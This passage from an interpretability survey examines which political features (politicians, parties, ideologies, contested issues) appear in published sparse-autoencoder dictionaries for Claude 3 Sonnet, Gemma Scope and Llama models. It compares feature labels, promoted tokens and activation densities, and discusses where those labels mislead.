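Neither list has a label for elections, voting, legislatures, gun control, taxation or climate policy. Both lists include only selected features, so these gaps don't show that Claude lacks such features.

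### Thatcher and Lincoln

Templeton and colleagues show features for six famous people, all from the middle dictionary. Only Thatcher and Lincoln are politicians; the others are Richard Feynman, Albert Einstein, Rosalind Franklin and Amelia Earhart. The researchers report that each feature is active on descriptions of the person and on relevant historical context. For each feature, they print five excerpts, which they call representative, from its top activations.

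Two of the Thatcher excerpts concern her death in 2013. One is a tribute that calls her "a great lady", and the other is a forum headline linking to a BBC report. In a third, someone remembers watching her enter Downing Street. A fourth asks why so many working-class people voted for her in the 1980s, and the fifth is a line of dialogue about the "great confrontations" of her time as prime minister. The visible part of the Downing Street excerpt refers to her only as "her". This fits the claim that the feature responds to more than her name, although the name may appear just before the visible text.

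The tribute is admiring, the headline is neutral, and the question about working-class voters presents Thatcher's success as puzzling. This variety suggests that the feature responds to Thatcher as a subject, but none of the excerpts is plainly hostile, and five are too few to confirm it. If a third of the strongest passages were hostile, a random sample of five would include none of them about 13% of the time, and these five were not chosen at random.

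Four of the five Lincoln excerpts look like dialogue from films or television. In one, a speaker mentions the Civil War and someone asks, "Did you know that Abraham Lincoln freed all the slaves?" Another is about a play told from the viewpoint of one of Lincoln's admirers. The fifth is a forum headline, "Why Abe Lincoln Would be Homeless Today".

The excerpts probably contain so much dialogue because the reference corpus includes subtitles. According to Willison (2024), the standard version of The Pile has two collections of subtitles that a copyright-cleared version leaves out. Templeton and colleagues removed only "books3", so the subtitles would have stayed in. The headlines, each followed by a username, resemble posts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Excerpts for other features in the paper use the forum's abbreviation, "HN".

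The two entries therefore show Thatcher mostly in online discussions, including forum posts, and Lincoln mostly as a character in scripts. None of the ten excerpts appears to come from a speech, a manifesto or a parliamentary record, and the visible text never names the Conservative Party or the Republican Party. This doesn't show that the features are unconnected to party politics, because the excerpts would have been very different if Anthropic had run the same features on parliamentary debates.

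### Politics inside country features

Templeton and colleagues also show features for four countries, all from the largest dictionary. Each feature activates strongly only on references to its country, and many activate on descriptions of the country as well as on its name. People often describe a country through its government, so the excerpts contain a good deal of politics even though the labels name only a place.

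One excerpt for the Rwanda feature (34M/805282) mentions "Paul Kagame, the ruler of Rwanda", and another refers to the country's "social upheaval" a generation ago. In an excerpt for the Canada feature (34M/29297045), someone complains that the country "used to seem like the last bastion of decent civilization" and blames "Harper et al", meaning Stephen Harper, prime minister from 2006 to 2015. Two other Canada excerpts mention its public health care.

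The excerpts for Belgium (34M/5381828) include the headline "500 days without a government", from the long coalition talks of 2010 and 2011. Two more describe the country's language divide, which also separates its political parties. The excerpts for Iceland (34M/32188099) include a headline about equal pay, a reference to "the oldest democracy in Northern Europe" and a sentence about the election of a female president in 1980. Of all the excerpts for people and countries, that sentence and the question about Thatcher's voters come closest to the subject of elections.

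A count of only the features with political labels would miss all of this. However, an excerpt can rank high because of the word "Canada" alone, so the one about Harper doesn't show that the feature responds to him. A sentence that mentions Harper but nothing else Canadian would be a better test, but nobody outside Anthropic can run it on Claude 3 Sonnet. The excerpts also don't show whether Harper and Kagame have features of their own.

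Politics also appears in features that aren't about places. Feature 1M/284095 represents internal conflicts and dilemmas, and one of its excerpts discusses the "quandary" of a "Mr. Thiel". The passage follows a cut-off web address ending in "n-national-convention", so it is probably about the investor Peter Thiel, who spoke at the Republican convention in 2016. The feature presumably fires on his dilemma rather than the convention.

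### Parties, support and criticism

The three entries under "Politics" in Templeton and colleagues' appendix have labels that suggest a position: support for Trump, criticism of the left or Democrats, and criticism of the right or Republicans. The criticism entries cover both sides, but the Trump entry has no counterpart for a Democratic politician. Neither of Anthropic's lists has a label for a party itself, or for any party outside the United States.

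Each criticism label combines an ideology with an American party, but a passage may criticise one without the other. For example, a socialist might attack the Democrats for being too close to business, or a critic of left-wing politics might attack the British Labour Party. The label doesn't show which of these passages would activate feature 1M/461441. Both criticism features come from the smallest dictionary, so a larger one might split these cases between several features.

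These labels are weak evidence that the features track a stance, because Claude wrote most of the appendix's descriptions and the researchers don't mark the ones they wrote by hand. In the October post, Anthropic warns that its automatic labels capture the topics of the text a feature fires on and don't necessarily indicate the feature's direction. Feature 77390, for example, could in principle fire on angry arguments about Republicans from either side.

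The Trump feature is not evidence that Claude supports Trump, even if its label is accurate. A model trained on a wide range of text has to predict what Trump's supporters write, and recognising their writing helps it do so. Templeton and colleagues make a similar point about deception, distinguishing between knowing about lies and lying.

### Power, hatred and contested issues

The team listed other political subjects in the rest of the appendix for other reasons. Besides political revolution, the power-seeking group includes features for the desire to seize power (34M/25933056) and for world domination and global hegemony (34M/25900636). These two features could respond to coups and empires, but also to the plots of fantasy novels, and the paper prints no excerpts to show which.

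Templeton and colleagues print excerpts for one feature with a political-sounding description, 34M/29589962. They introduce it as a feature for "coups and treacherous turns", but their appendix labels it "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event". None of the five excerpts is about a coup. They include a company that changes its behaviour after a takeover, a platform that adds advertising once it dominates its market, and a prosecutor who need not keep a promise. The appendix label fits these excerpts much better than "coups", which would mislead anyone searching for features for political violence.

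Templeton and colleagues left the examples for most features related to racism, sexism and hatred out of the main text because the strongest ones tend to be very offensive. The appendix still gives identifiers and labels for many of these features, with a warning that some of the linked examples contain hateful content. The team deliberately did not link to examples when discussing another feature, which is active on drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence.

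The researchers note that even when a bias feature fires most strongly on "a racist screed", its weaker activations can correspond to subtler discrimination. The feature for racist claims about crime (34M/13890342) might fire most strongly on open abuse and more weakly on an ordinary newspaper column about crime and immigration. If so, using it to detect racism would also flag some mainstream political arguments. The label doesn't show how often this would happen.

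The vaccine entry (34M/13027110) has a similar problem, because its label combines misinformation, conspiracy theories and opposition to vaccine mandates. A person can oppose mandates on civil liberties grounds without believing anything false about vaccines. Claude may represent both kinds of opposition with the same direction, or the strongest examples may have been conspiracy theories and the labelling model may have added the rest. Citing this entry as evidence that Claude treats opposition to mandates as misinformation assumes the first explanation.

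### The October 2024 labels

Seven of the 29 features in the October study have explicitly political labels. Durmus groups them as two for political neutrality, three for ideologies and two for specific issues. Anthropic used them to test whether steering changes the model's answers on abortion and immigration. The list is in the second appendix, although the post directs readers to the first. Neither document includes top activations for these features, so readers can interpret them only by their labels.

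The post also uses names that differ from the features' full labels. It calls 34M/27089503 "Left-wing political ideologies", but the full label is about *mentions* of left-wing, progressive or liberal politics. These mentions can be hostile, so the full label describes a subject feature more than a stance feature. The post calls 34M/25929790 "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance", but its label in the appendix is "Pro-life, anti-abortion", which would also fit a feature that fires on neutral reports about the anti-abortion movement.

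The post's "Political neutrality and independence" is probably 34M/18968591, since only that one of the two political neutrality labels includes the word "independence". The feature that the post describes as specific to immigration is 34M/24676708. Its full label is much narrower, covering the idea that immigrants or foreigners take jobs from native workers. This argument is typical of people who want less immigration, but economists who dispute it also write about it at length. The label begins "This neuron fires for", although the entry is a feature, not a neuron.

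The post also refers to a "discrimination awareness" feature, but no entry in the appendix has that label. Three entries are in the discrimination group, and a fourth, 34M/28650777, covers "Gender norms, sexuality, discrimination". The post separately discusses a feature for gender bias awareness (34M/24442848). The name "discrimination awareness" doesn't clearly match any of these, so the feature can't be reliably assigned an identifier.

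No label among the 29 refers to conservatism or right-wing politics. The closest are the two features for republicanism, but it is unclear whether the word refers to the American party. The phrase "republican thought and ideas" sounds more like the political theory that favours government without a monarch. Durmus lists both under political ideologies next to the left-wing feature, so the researchers may have meant them as its counterpart, but they don't explain the choice. The pro-life feature concerns one issue associated with the American right, not a whole ideology.

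The lack of a right-wing label must partly reflect how the team chose its features. The feature for support of Trump comes from the same 34M dictionary, and Anthropic had already published it in May, but it isn't among the 29 chosen. The October study can therefore show the effect of amplifying a broad left-wing feature, but it has no clear equivalent for the right. This imbalance is not evidence that Claude represents the left in more detail.

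There are more features for neutrality than for ideologies. Besides the two for political neutrality, there are two for neutrality and objectivity in general (34M/7014000 and 34M/10975616) and two for balanced views (34M/17537391 and 34M/18821214). These features are especially relevant to politics because they might be active when Claude declines to take sides. But the dictionary's training text contained no chat transcripts, so they may mainly represent discussions of impartial judges or independent newspapers, and their labels would be the same either way.

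Labels for the same feature also changed between May and October. In the May paper, 34M/13259199 is about gender stereotypes that associate behaviours, traits and roles with men or women. In October its label is "Gender stereotypes, sexist beliefs". The October label implies that the text expresses a belief, whereas the May description would also fit an article that criticises stereotypes.

### How much of the dictionary outsiders can see

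The table above has 20 entries, while the largest Claude dictionary alone has about 12 million live features. If only one in 10,000 of those were mainly political (a rate invented for illustration), there would be about 1,200 political features, so the published selection could be a small fraction of the total.

The share of hostile or extreme entries reflects the purpose of Anthropic's lists, so it can't be used to estimate how much of Claude's political knowledge is about conflict. Templeton and colleagues identified the people and countries by manual inspection, with the aim of "providing a flavor" of the dictionaries. They compiled the appendix for safety research, and Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic chose the October features to study bias. Safety researchers have more reason to list hatred, extremism and attempts to seize power, while a survey of politics would probably have included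 ministries, court rulings and local councils.

Because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, Templeton and colleagues also withheld its size, left the units off some graphs and used a simplified tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. Each identifier in the paper links to a larger random sample of activations, which helps readers check a label. But even a complete set of samples would show only how the features respond to passages Anthropic selected from its reference corpus.

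The entries also apply only to a model that Anthropic released in March 2024, so nobody can look them up in newer Claude models. Anthropic has since also worked on Natural Language Autoencoders, a method that trains Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text.

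## Which political features does Gemma Scope contain?

Google DeepMind released every feature in Gemma Scope, whereas Anthropic chose which Claude features to publish. Researchers can therefore search Neuronpedia for political subjects of their own choosing. The table below covers a fixed list of politicians, parties, ideologies, elections and contested issues. The search found entries for about half of the list, including all four contested issues but no politician from outside the United States.

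For each layer and width, Lieberum and colleagues released several dictionaries that differ in how many features are active on an average token. A Neuronpedia identifier refers to one of these dictionaries. For example, the dictionary in gemma-2-2b/14-gemmascope-res-16k/328 has 84 features active on average. Layer numbers start at zero, and the team recorded the residual stream after each layer, so even a layer 0 feature can reflect neighbouring words. The team kept every feature's direction at length 1 during training, so a feature can't have high promoted-token scores merely because its direction is long.

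In the table, "2B" and "9B" are Gemma 2 models, and a dash marks an unconfirmed detail. If an entry has several labels, the table gives one. "Not found in the pages searched" means that a search for the term returned no matching Gemma Scope entry, and "not searched" means that the search did not cover the term by name. Neither shows that the model lacks the concept. The comparison uses labels, promoted tokens and densities but not top activations, so its conclusions about when a feature fires are tentative.

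| Search term | Model, layer | Width | Index | Label, shortened | Labelled by | Leading promoted tokens | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 2B, 1 | 16K | 13451 | References to Donald Trump | GPT-4o mini | "FontOfSize", "fight", "Trump" | 0.085% |
| | 2B, 2 | 16K | 15034 | Trump and controversies or emotions surrounding him | GPT-4o mini | 大 ("big"), "Villa" | 0.087% |
| | 2B, 14 | 16K | 328 | Trump and his actions | GPT-4o mini | "Trump", "Donald" | 0.210% |
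| | 9B, 31 | 16K | 10952 | Trump and his actions or controversies | GPT-4o mini | "Trump", "Donald" | 0.525% |
| Obama | 9B, 2 | 16K | 13912 | Obama and related political figures | GPT-4o mini | "Obama", "Biden" | 0.319% |
| | 9B chat-tuned, 20 | 131K | 38207 | President Barack Obama | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | "pushFollow", "colleagues" | 0.012% |
| Merkel | | | | Not found in the pages searched | | | |
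| Modi, Xi | | | | Not searched | | | |
| US Democrats and Republicans | 2B, 2 | – | – | Parties, particularly the Republican Party | – | "Republican", "GOP" | 0.146% |
| | 2B, 15 | 16K | 2432 | Party affiliations and dynamics | GPT-4o mini | "Democrats", "Party" | 0.136% |
| | 2B, 24 | 16K | 9415 | The Democratic or Republican party | Gemini 2.0 Flash | "candidats", "governments", "Party" | 0.273% |
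| Parties in general | – | – | – | Political parties and their representatives | – | "Democrat", "PSOE" | 0.386% |
| | 9B, 9 | 16K | 9346 | Political parties and their representatives | GPT-4o mini | No clear theme | 0.337% |
| | 9B chat-tuned, 20 | 131K | 122398 | Political parties and their affiliations | GPT-4o mini | No clear theme | 0.020% |
| UK Labour, UK Conservatives, BJP | | | | Not searched | | | |
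| Conservatism | 2B, 1 | 16K | 4651 | "Conservative" in political contexts | GPT-4o mini | – | – |
| | 2B, 20 | 16K | 8052 | Ideological conflicts and political struggles | GPT-4o mini | "conservative", "liberal" | 0.626% |
| | 2B, 24 | 16K | 2899 | Conservatism and economic policies | GPT-4o mini | "liberal", "conservative" | 0.527% |
| Socialism (nearest entries) | 2B, 7 | 16K | 14789 | Marxism-Leninism, including critiques | GPT-4o mini | – | – |
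| | 9B, 8 | 16K | 6274 | Communism and Marxist ideology | GPT-4o mini | – | – |
| | 2B, 24 | – | – | Marxism and associated concepts | – | "class", "bourgeois", "workers" | 0.277% |
| Fascism | 2B, 5 | 16K | 11778 | Fascism, extremism, far-right ideology | GPT-4o mini | – | – |
| | 9B chat-tuned, 20 | 131K | 62978 | The Nazi party and related events | GPT-4o mini | – | – |
| | Gemma 3 27B chat-tuned, 16 | 262K | 120020 | Fascism and fascist political concepts | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Punctuation, "fasc" | 0.002% |
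| Libertarianism | | | | Not found in the pages searched | | | |
| Elections in general | Gemma 3 27B chat-tuned, 31 | 262K | 56650 | Election cycle | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | "outes", "ulaire" | 0.002% |
| US votes of 2016 and 2020, Brexit | | | | Not searched | | | |
| Abortion | 9B, 9 | 16K | 8898 | Abortion and reproductive health | GPT-4o mini | "abortion", "aborto" | 0.245% |
| | 9B chat-tuned, 31 | 16K | 15600 | Abortion and reproductive rights | GPT-4o mini | "abortion", "aborto" | 0.214% |
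| Gun control | 9B, 2 | 16K | 4307 | Firearms or guns | GPT-4o mini | – | – |
| | 2B, 20 | 16K | 11601 | Gun control and legislation | GPT-4o mini | "gun", "firearms" | 0.156% |
| | 9B chat-tuned, 20 | 131K | 111524 | Gun control and school safety | GPT-4o mini | "firearm", "handgun" | 0.009% |
| Immigration | 2B, 11 | 16K | 1903 | Immigration and citizenship processes | GPT-4o mini | "immigration", "visa" | 0.465% |
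| | 9B, 20 | 16K | 1652 | Immigration policies and their consequences | GPT-4o mini | No clear theme | 0.526% |
| Taxation | 2B, 0 | – | – | Taxation and tax-related topics | – | "taxes", "tax" | 0.493% |
| | 2B, 17 | 16K | 11558 | Taxation and fiscal policy | GPT-4o mini | "taxes", "tax" | 0.086% |
| | 2B, 25 | 16K | 2531 | Political opinion on government spending | GPT-4o mini | "taxes", "Obamacare" | 1.007% |

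### Trump, Obama and Merkel

The two later Trump entries are the clearest evidence of a feature for one politician. Feature 328, at layer 14 of the 2B model, promotes "Trump" and "Donald" in several capitalisations. Neuronpedia also lists the Chinese version of his surname and part of the Arabic one, so the feature isn't tied to one spelling and probably doesn't represent trump cards. The ten leading tokens for feature 10952, at layer 31 of the 9B model, are all forms of his name. Neither list includes "president", "Republican" or "White House", so there is no sign that either feature also represents his office or party.

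Feature 10952 may represent Trump in general, although its labels emphasize scandals. GPT-4o mini's label mentions his "actions or controversies", and a label on Neuronpedia that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote at a user's request adds allegations of corruption and illegal activity involving Trump and his associates. But the promoted tokens include no vocabulary of scandal, and the reference corpus is a simpler explanation for the labels. The corpus is a copyright-cleared version of The Pile, a collection from 2020, and news about Trump up to then often concerned investigations or his first impeachment. Passages that activated the feature only because they mentioned Trump would therefore often mention a scandal too. The feature fires on about one token in 190, so it probably stays active through much of an article about him instead of firing only on his name.

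The two entries from early layers of the 2B model are much less convincing. At layer 1, feature 13451 has a score of 0.61 for "Trump", the same as for "fight" and slightly less than for "FontOfSize", a programming term. At layer 2, the label for feature 15034 mentions the controversies and emotions around Trump, but his name is not among its ten leading tokens. The strongest token, at 1.30, is the Chinese character for "big", and Neuronpedia also lists several others that contain this character, as well as the character for "small". The list is too consistent to dismiss as noise, so the feature may respond to words about size, and GPT-4o mini may have mislabelled it because such words appeared in passages about Trump.

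The evidence for an Obama feature is weaker. Feature 13912, at layer 2 of the 9B model, promotes "Obama" (0.78) and "Biden" (0.65), which fits its label about Obama and related figures. The two men belong to the same party and served together as president and vice president, so the feature might represent the Obama administration, the Democratic Party or just two names that often appear together. Neuronpedia also lists "liver", "pig" and "pie" among the feature's top tokens, which no political interpretation explains.

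The other Obama entry, feature 38207, comes from the chat-tuned 9B model. GPT-4o mini labelled it "references to key individuals and their relationships", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled it "president Barack Obama". The promoted tokens include "colleagues" and the French word for friendship, which fit the first label slightly better, but most of the list is computer code or unrelated words. The feature fired about 380 times in the 3.1 million tokens of the reference corpus, which is rare enough for a feature about one person, but many other subjects are just as rare.

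One further Trump label is probably wrong. Besides sparse autoencoders, Lieberum and colleagues released transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts the output of one part of a layer from that part's input instead of rebuilding the same activity. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled transcoder feature 10982 at layer 25 as words related to Trump and his administration, "sometimes abbreviated as DDT". However, all ten tokens that Neuronpedia lists for the feature are related to "brief" in spelling, and a second label for it is "brief". The feature also fires on 3.259% of tokens, about one in 31. A feature for one politician would hardly fire that often in a corpus that also contains code and scientific papers.

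The nearest Gemma Scope result for Merkel was a feature labeled as relating to Germany and German identity (feature 12935 at layer 1 of the 2B model). GPT-2 small, a much smaller and older model, has a feature that promotes "Merkel" (1.47), "SPD" (1.20) and "chancellor" (1.18). Neuronpedia's labels for that feature cover German parties as well as Merkel, so it apparently also represents her office and rival parties. If GPT-2 small represents Merkel this clearly, Gemma 2 almost certainly does too, and the empty row is probably due to the limits of the search or the dictionaries.

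### Parties

Only one party entry has a label that singles out a party. This feature, at layer 2 of the 2B model, promotes "Republican" by 3.21, the highest score in the table, and "Democratic" by 1.80. At a feature strength of 1, that difference would multiply the odds of "Republican" over "Democratic" by about four. Neuronpedia also lists "REPUBLIC" among the promoted tokens, so the feature may partly respond to the word's spelling. Running it on a passage about the French Republic would test this.

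Feature 2432, at layer 15 of the same model, has a label that mentions no particular party, but its promoted tokens lean towards the Democrats. Neuronpedia lists five forms of "Democrat" or "Democratic", three of "party" and one of "Liberal", but no form of "Republican". The label doesn't show whether the feature fires on all parties and promotes one side's names more strongly, or fires mainly on Democrats.

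The best example of rival parties sharing a feature is an entry whose model and index remain unconfirmed. It promotes "Democrats", "Tories", "Liberal", "Conservative" and "PSOE", the initials of Spain's main centre-left party. Neuronpedia's scores for these five tokens range from 0.83 to 0.94, so the feature promotes parties of the left and right in several countries by similar amounts. Feature 9346 at layer 9 of the 9B model has the same label, "references to political parties and their representatives", but it promotes "wired" and the German word for wire, and its top ten tokens include no party name.

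Feature 9415 in layer 24 shows why a party feature need not promote party names. One of its three labels is "the Democratic or Republican party". According to Neuronpedia, the tokens it promotes include "Party", "candidate", "lawmakers", "nominee" and "leader", which are all natural next words after "Democratic" or "Republican". Layer 24 is the second-last layer of the 2B model, so the feature probably helps predict the next word once a party's name has appeared. A single feature could do this for both parties because these words can follow either name.

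### Ideologies

Two features in the 2B model each promote the words for both main opposing camps in American politics. Feature 8052, at layer 20, promotes "conservative" by 1.29 and "liberal" by 1.22. Its three labels describe ideological conflicts, a list of ideologies from communism to conservatism, and political ideologies and affiliations. Feature 2899, at layer 24, promotes "liberal" by 1.23 and "conservative" by 1.21, a difference that would change the odds between the two words by about 2%.

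GPT-4o mini described feature 2899 as political discourse "focused on conservatism and economic policies". Anyone who used it as a conservatism feature because of that label would probably be wrong, since it promotes "moderate" and "progressive" as well as "conservative". Neuronpedia has two better labels for it, "Political ideologies" and "'more' followed by political descriptors". The second fits a late layer well, because any of those three words could continue a sentence such as "The new leader is more".

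Gemma 2 2B may still have separate directions for the two camps despite the shared feature. An independently trained dictionary of 32,768 features for layer 12 of the same model includes one whose leading tokens on Neuronpedia are all forms of "liberal". The difference may be due to the autoencoder's layer, width or training.

No entry has a label for socialism itself. The closest fully listed entry, at layer 24 of the 2B model, promotes "class", "bourgeois", "workers", "Trotsky" and "Luxemburg" (the socialist Rosa Luxemburg). Marxists, historians and critics of Marxism all use this vocabulary. Neuronpedia gives the feature three labels, which range from "dictatorship of the proletariat" to "Political or ideological discussion". It fires on 0.277% of tokens, or about one in 360, which is too often for a feature limited to the proletariat, so the broader label probably describes its weaker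 activations.

Neuronpedia lists "communist" (−1.34), "socialist" (−1.22) and "Marxist" (−1.05) among the tokens whose probability is lowered by a transcoder feature labeled "communism". The feature may fire after such a word and help prevent the model from repeating it. Someone who assumed from the label that the feature makes the model talk about communism would be wrong about its direct effect.

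The three fascism entries come from three models, and their labels differ in scope. One combines fascism with extremism and the far right, another covers the Nazi party and historical events, and the third covers fascist political concepts. A search for fascism can therefore return features about a historical period as well as an ideology. For libertarianism, the search found matches only in an older Gemma dictionary outside Gemma Scope. On Neuronpedia, one feature in that dictionary promotes both "liberty" and "libertarian", so it may represent a family of words more than the political movement.

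### Contested issues

The two abortion features promote the word "abortion" but neither side's slogans. At layer 9 of the 9B model, the leading tokens are "abortion" in several forms and its Spanish and Portuguese equivalent. Neuronpedia also lists "Planned", probably from "Planned Parenthood", but supporters and opponents of abortion both mention that organisation. At layer 31 of the chat-tuned model, the score for "abortion" is 1.66, compared with 0.81 at layer 9, and the list includes "miscarriage". Neither list contains "pro-life", "pro-choice" or "unborn". The lists are consistent with features for the topic, but they don't prove that both sides' passages activate the features equally.

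The gun control features are less political than their labels suggest. GPT-4o mini described feature 11601 in the 2B model as "topics related to gun control and legislation", but two Gemini models described it as guns and firearms. All ten tokens Neuronpedia lists for it are forms of "gun" or "firearm". For feature 111524 in the chat-tuned 9B model, GPT-4o mini's label again includes gun control, along with school safety, while Gemini's covers only firearms and weapons. The tokens this feature promotes are mostly types of handgun. Either feature might fire on a hunting guide or a crime report, but a search for "gun control" would still find it.

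Labels for the immigration entries also vary in reliability. Feature 1903 in the 2B model promotes "immigration", "visa" and "visas", which fits its label about immigration and citizenship processes. Neuronpedia's list of its promoted tokens contains neither "illegal" nor "undocumented", which often mark opposing positions in the American debate. Feature 1652 in the 9B model has a similar label from GPT-4o mini, but Claude 3.5 Haiku described it as political and governmental terminology. None of its promoted tokens concerns immigration, and the only recognisable English word among the top ten is "supposedly". The feature could respond to sceptical writing about government policy, but one word is very little evidence for that.

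Feature 2531, at layer 25 of the 2B model, comes closest to representing political opinion. GPT-4o mini's label includes the phrase "expressions of political opinion". The promoted tokens on Neuronpedia include "Obamacare", "socialism" and "entitlements", which are common in conservative criticism of government spending, but also "corporations", a frequent target of criticism from the left. The feature fires on about one token in a hundred, so it may respond to a broad range of argumentative writing about government. Other entries also seem to represent a kind of writing rather than a subject. Feature 4899 at layer 12 of the 2B model has the label "phrases related to political commentary" on Neuronpedia, and a Gemma 3 transcoder feature (layer 15, index 17618) has the label "political science citations".

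### From early to late layers

For three subjects, the main word scores higher in the entry from the later layer. "Trump" rises from 0.61 at layer 1 to 1.42 at layer 14 of the 2B model, and "taxes" rises from 0.97 at layer 0 to 1.31 at layer 17. "Abortion" also scores higher at layer 31 than at layer 9, but the layer 31 entry comes from the chat-tuned model. The increase makes sense because a direction near the end of the model passes through fewer layers before it affects the choice of the next word.

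Early features are not necessarily vaguer or more common than late ones. The Republican feature at layer 2 has a higher score for its main word than any later feature in the table. The taxation feature at layer 0 already has a coherent list, including Neuronpedia's last entry, "taxpayers". Its density of 0.493% is almost six times that of the layer 17 feature, whereas the Trump features fire more often at later layers. These comparisons match features by label, and features with similar labels at different layers may represent different things.

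### From narrow to wide dictionaries

Gun-related features are the closest example of feature splitting, although the two entries come from different models. Feature 11601, in a dictionary of 16,384, has a density of 0.156% and promotes general words such as "gun" and "firearms". Feature 111524, in a dictionary of 131,072, has a density of 0.009% and promotes more specific words such as "handgun" and "pistol". The larger dictionary has eight times as many features, but its gun feature fires about one-seventeenth as often. It would need about 17 features of that density to match feature 11601, assuming that no two fired on the same token.

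Splitting would produce this pattern, but the comparison can't establish that splitting caused it. The first feature comes from the base 2B model and the second from the chat-tuned 9B model. Layer 20 is also close to the end of the first model but near the middle of the second. A proper test would use a single layer of one model. Lieberum and colleagues released dictionaries for this purpose at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, with widths that double at each step from about 16,000 to 524,000 features. The dictionaries have matching sparsity settings, so width is the main difference between them.

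A researcher could run the same passages about guns through each of these dictionaries and list the features that fire. A feature in the narrow dictionary would clearly have split if several features in a wider one were close to it by cosine similarity and divided its passages between them, for example into pistols, hunting rifles and gun laws. The researcher would need this comparison to tell whether gun control has its own feature in the wider dictionary.

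Lieberum and colleagues note that the sparsity penalty could also encourage a wide dictionary to learn frequent combinations of existing features instead of new ones. For example, a token in a report on a school shooting might activate one feature for schools and another for guns. The penalty in Gemma Scope counts active features, so replacing the pair with a single "guns in schools" feature would lower the penalty on that token by one unit. GPT-4o mini's label for feature 111524, which mentions gun control and school safety, would fit such a combination. But none of the tokens that Neuronpedia lists as promoted by this feature concerns schools, so the label could also come from a few prominent passages about school shootings.

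The wider Gemma 2 entries with known densities all fire rarely, with densities between 0.009% and 0.020%, compared with 0.085% to 1.007% for the 16K entries in the table. For entries about parties in general, density falls from 0.337% in the 16K dictionary to 0.020% in the wider one, a gap as large as the one for guns. This agrees with the team's finding that most features in wide dictionaries fire less often. Much of a narrow dictionary can also cover subjects other than politics. For example, many of the 16,384 features that Hussein and colleagues mapped concern programming.

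Rare features can still be numerous. In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) counted about seven times as many active features per political statement in a Gemma dictionary of 131,072 features as in a Llama dictionary of similar width.

### Gemma 3 entries

The political entries found for Gemma 3 are harder to interpret than most of those for Gemma 2. The "election cycle" feature, index 56650 at layer 31 of the chat-tuned 27B model, was the only election entry the search found in either Gemma Scope release. It promotes "race" and "whelming", which could complete "overwhelming", as in a large victory. Neuronpedia also lists an Arabic fragment that can end the words for "parliamentary" and "German". These tokens are compatible with elections, but a reader would not connect them to elections without the label. An older dictionary for Gemma 2B, the first-generation model, has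 a more explicit entry, 6-res-jb/5501, whose Neuronpedia label, written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, mentions parties, election results and voting patterns.

The promoted tokens for the Gemma 3 fascism feature are also weak evidence. "Fasc" has a score of 0.62, lower than the scores for a slash, a line break and a comma. Neuronpedia calculated the feature's density of 0.002% on 238,145 passages of 512 tokens, or about 122 million tokens, so the feature fired roughly 2,400 times. These passages come from chatbot conversations, whereas those for Gemma 2 come from The Pile, so the density may be lower than in Gemma 2 partly because fascism comes up less often in users' chats than in books and articles.

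The Gemma 3 labels are also more recent. According to a notice on Neuronpedia's demo page for Gemma Scope 2, the site expected to finish uploading data and generating labels by 26 January 2026. The demo focuses on safety-related features in the 27B model and has no political collection. For general use, Google recommends Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with about 64,000 or 256,000 features, which are wider than the 16K dictionaries behind most of the Gemma 2 entries in the table.

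## Which political features do the Llama atlases contain?

The search terms used for Gemma Scope produced far fewer matches in Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, where only conservatism led to a matching entry. Llama Scope, the academic atlas for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, has entries for Trump, Biden, the main American parties, several ideologies, elections and gun control. This contrast is weak evidence of a difference between the two models, because the search apparently covered only some of Goodfire's entries.

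### Goodfire's map and its training text

Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) introduces an interactive map of the features at one intermediate layer. Goodfire drew it with UMAP, which flattens many dimensions onto a plane while trying to keep similar items close together. The post gives six groups of features as examples: cognitive biases, biomedical knowledge, programming, physics, individual characters, and abstractions of names such as placeholders and prefixes. None is political, but Goodfire calls the selection "by no means exhaustive", so the full map could contain a political group. The features named in Goodfire's launch post for Ember, its interface for programmers, aren't political either. Three of them, including "partial ownership stakes", helped classify the mood of financial texts.

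Many features on the edges of the map concern the format of chats, such as the knowledge cutoff date that appears in every conversation. They reflect the chatbot conversations in the training dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Goodfire chose this dataset after trials on the earlier Llama 3 8B. Adding web text and other sources made the features more diverse, but far more of them were dead or fired very rarely, and the rest seemed less suitable for steering. Goodfire suspects that a more varied dataset of the same size has fewer examples of each concept, so each feature gets less training.

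A dictionary trained only on chats gets its political features from the topics people raise with a chatbot. Users probably mention Trump often and a Belgian finance minister rarely. Goodfire acknowledges that its training text is comparatively limited and that its dictionaries capture only a fraction of what the models compute.

### What Goodfire removed

In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, McGrath lists three kinds of features that Goodfire filtered out before releasing Ember: features associated with harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. The list doesn't mention politics. Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the features for Llama 3.3 70B and about 30% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both figures include dead features, so the share removed as harmful is smaller. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crime, which Goodfire traces to parts of the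 chat collection.

Whether any political features were among them is unknown. An ordinary feature for a party or an election fits none of the three categories, but one for terrorism or ethnic hatred might. Neuronpedia's indices for the 70B dictionary run to at least 65,011, so 3.5% would be about 2,300 features. That total could include many political features if Goodfire had targeted them, but nothing in the company's account suggests that it did.

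The filter may not affect the entries that people can now browse. Goodfire released the weights of both dictionaries in January 2025, but it didn't specify in its announcement whether it had first removed the filtered features. It did offer safety researchers access to a complete version on request.

### Entries in the layer 50 dictionary

Neuronpedia hosts the 70B dictionary as 50-resid-post-gf. The table gives the result for each search term.

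| Search term | Result in 50-resid-post-gf |
|---|---|
| Trump, Obama | Not found in the pages searched |
| Merkel, Modi, Xi | Not searched |
| US Democrats and Republicans | Not found in the pages searched |
| UK and Indian parties | Not searched |
| Conservatism | 33683, "traditional conservative values" |
| Socialism, fascism | Not found in the pages searched |
| Libertarianism | Not searched |
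| Voting in general | Not found in the pages searched |
| US votes of 2016 and 2020, Brexit | Not searched |
| Abortion, gun control, immigration, taxation | Not found in the pages searched |

Further searches for Biden and communism also found nothing. As with Gemma Scope, none of these results shows that the model lacks the concept.

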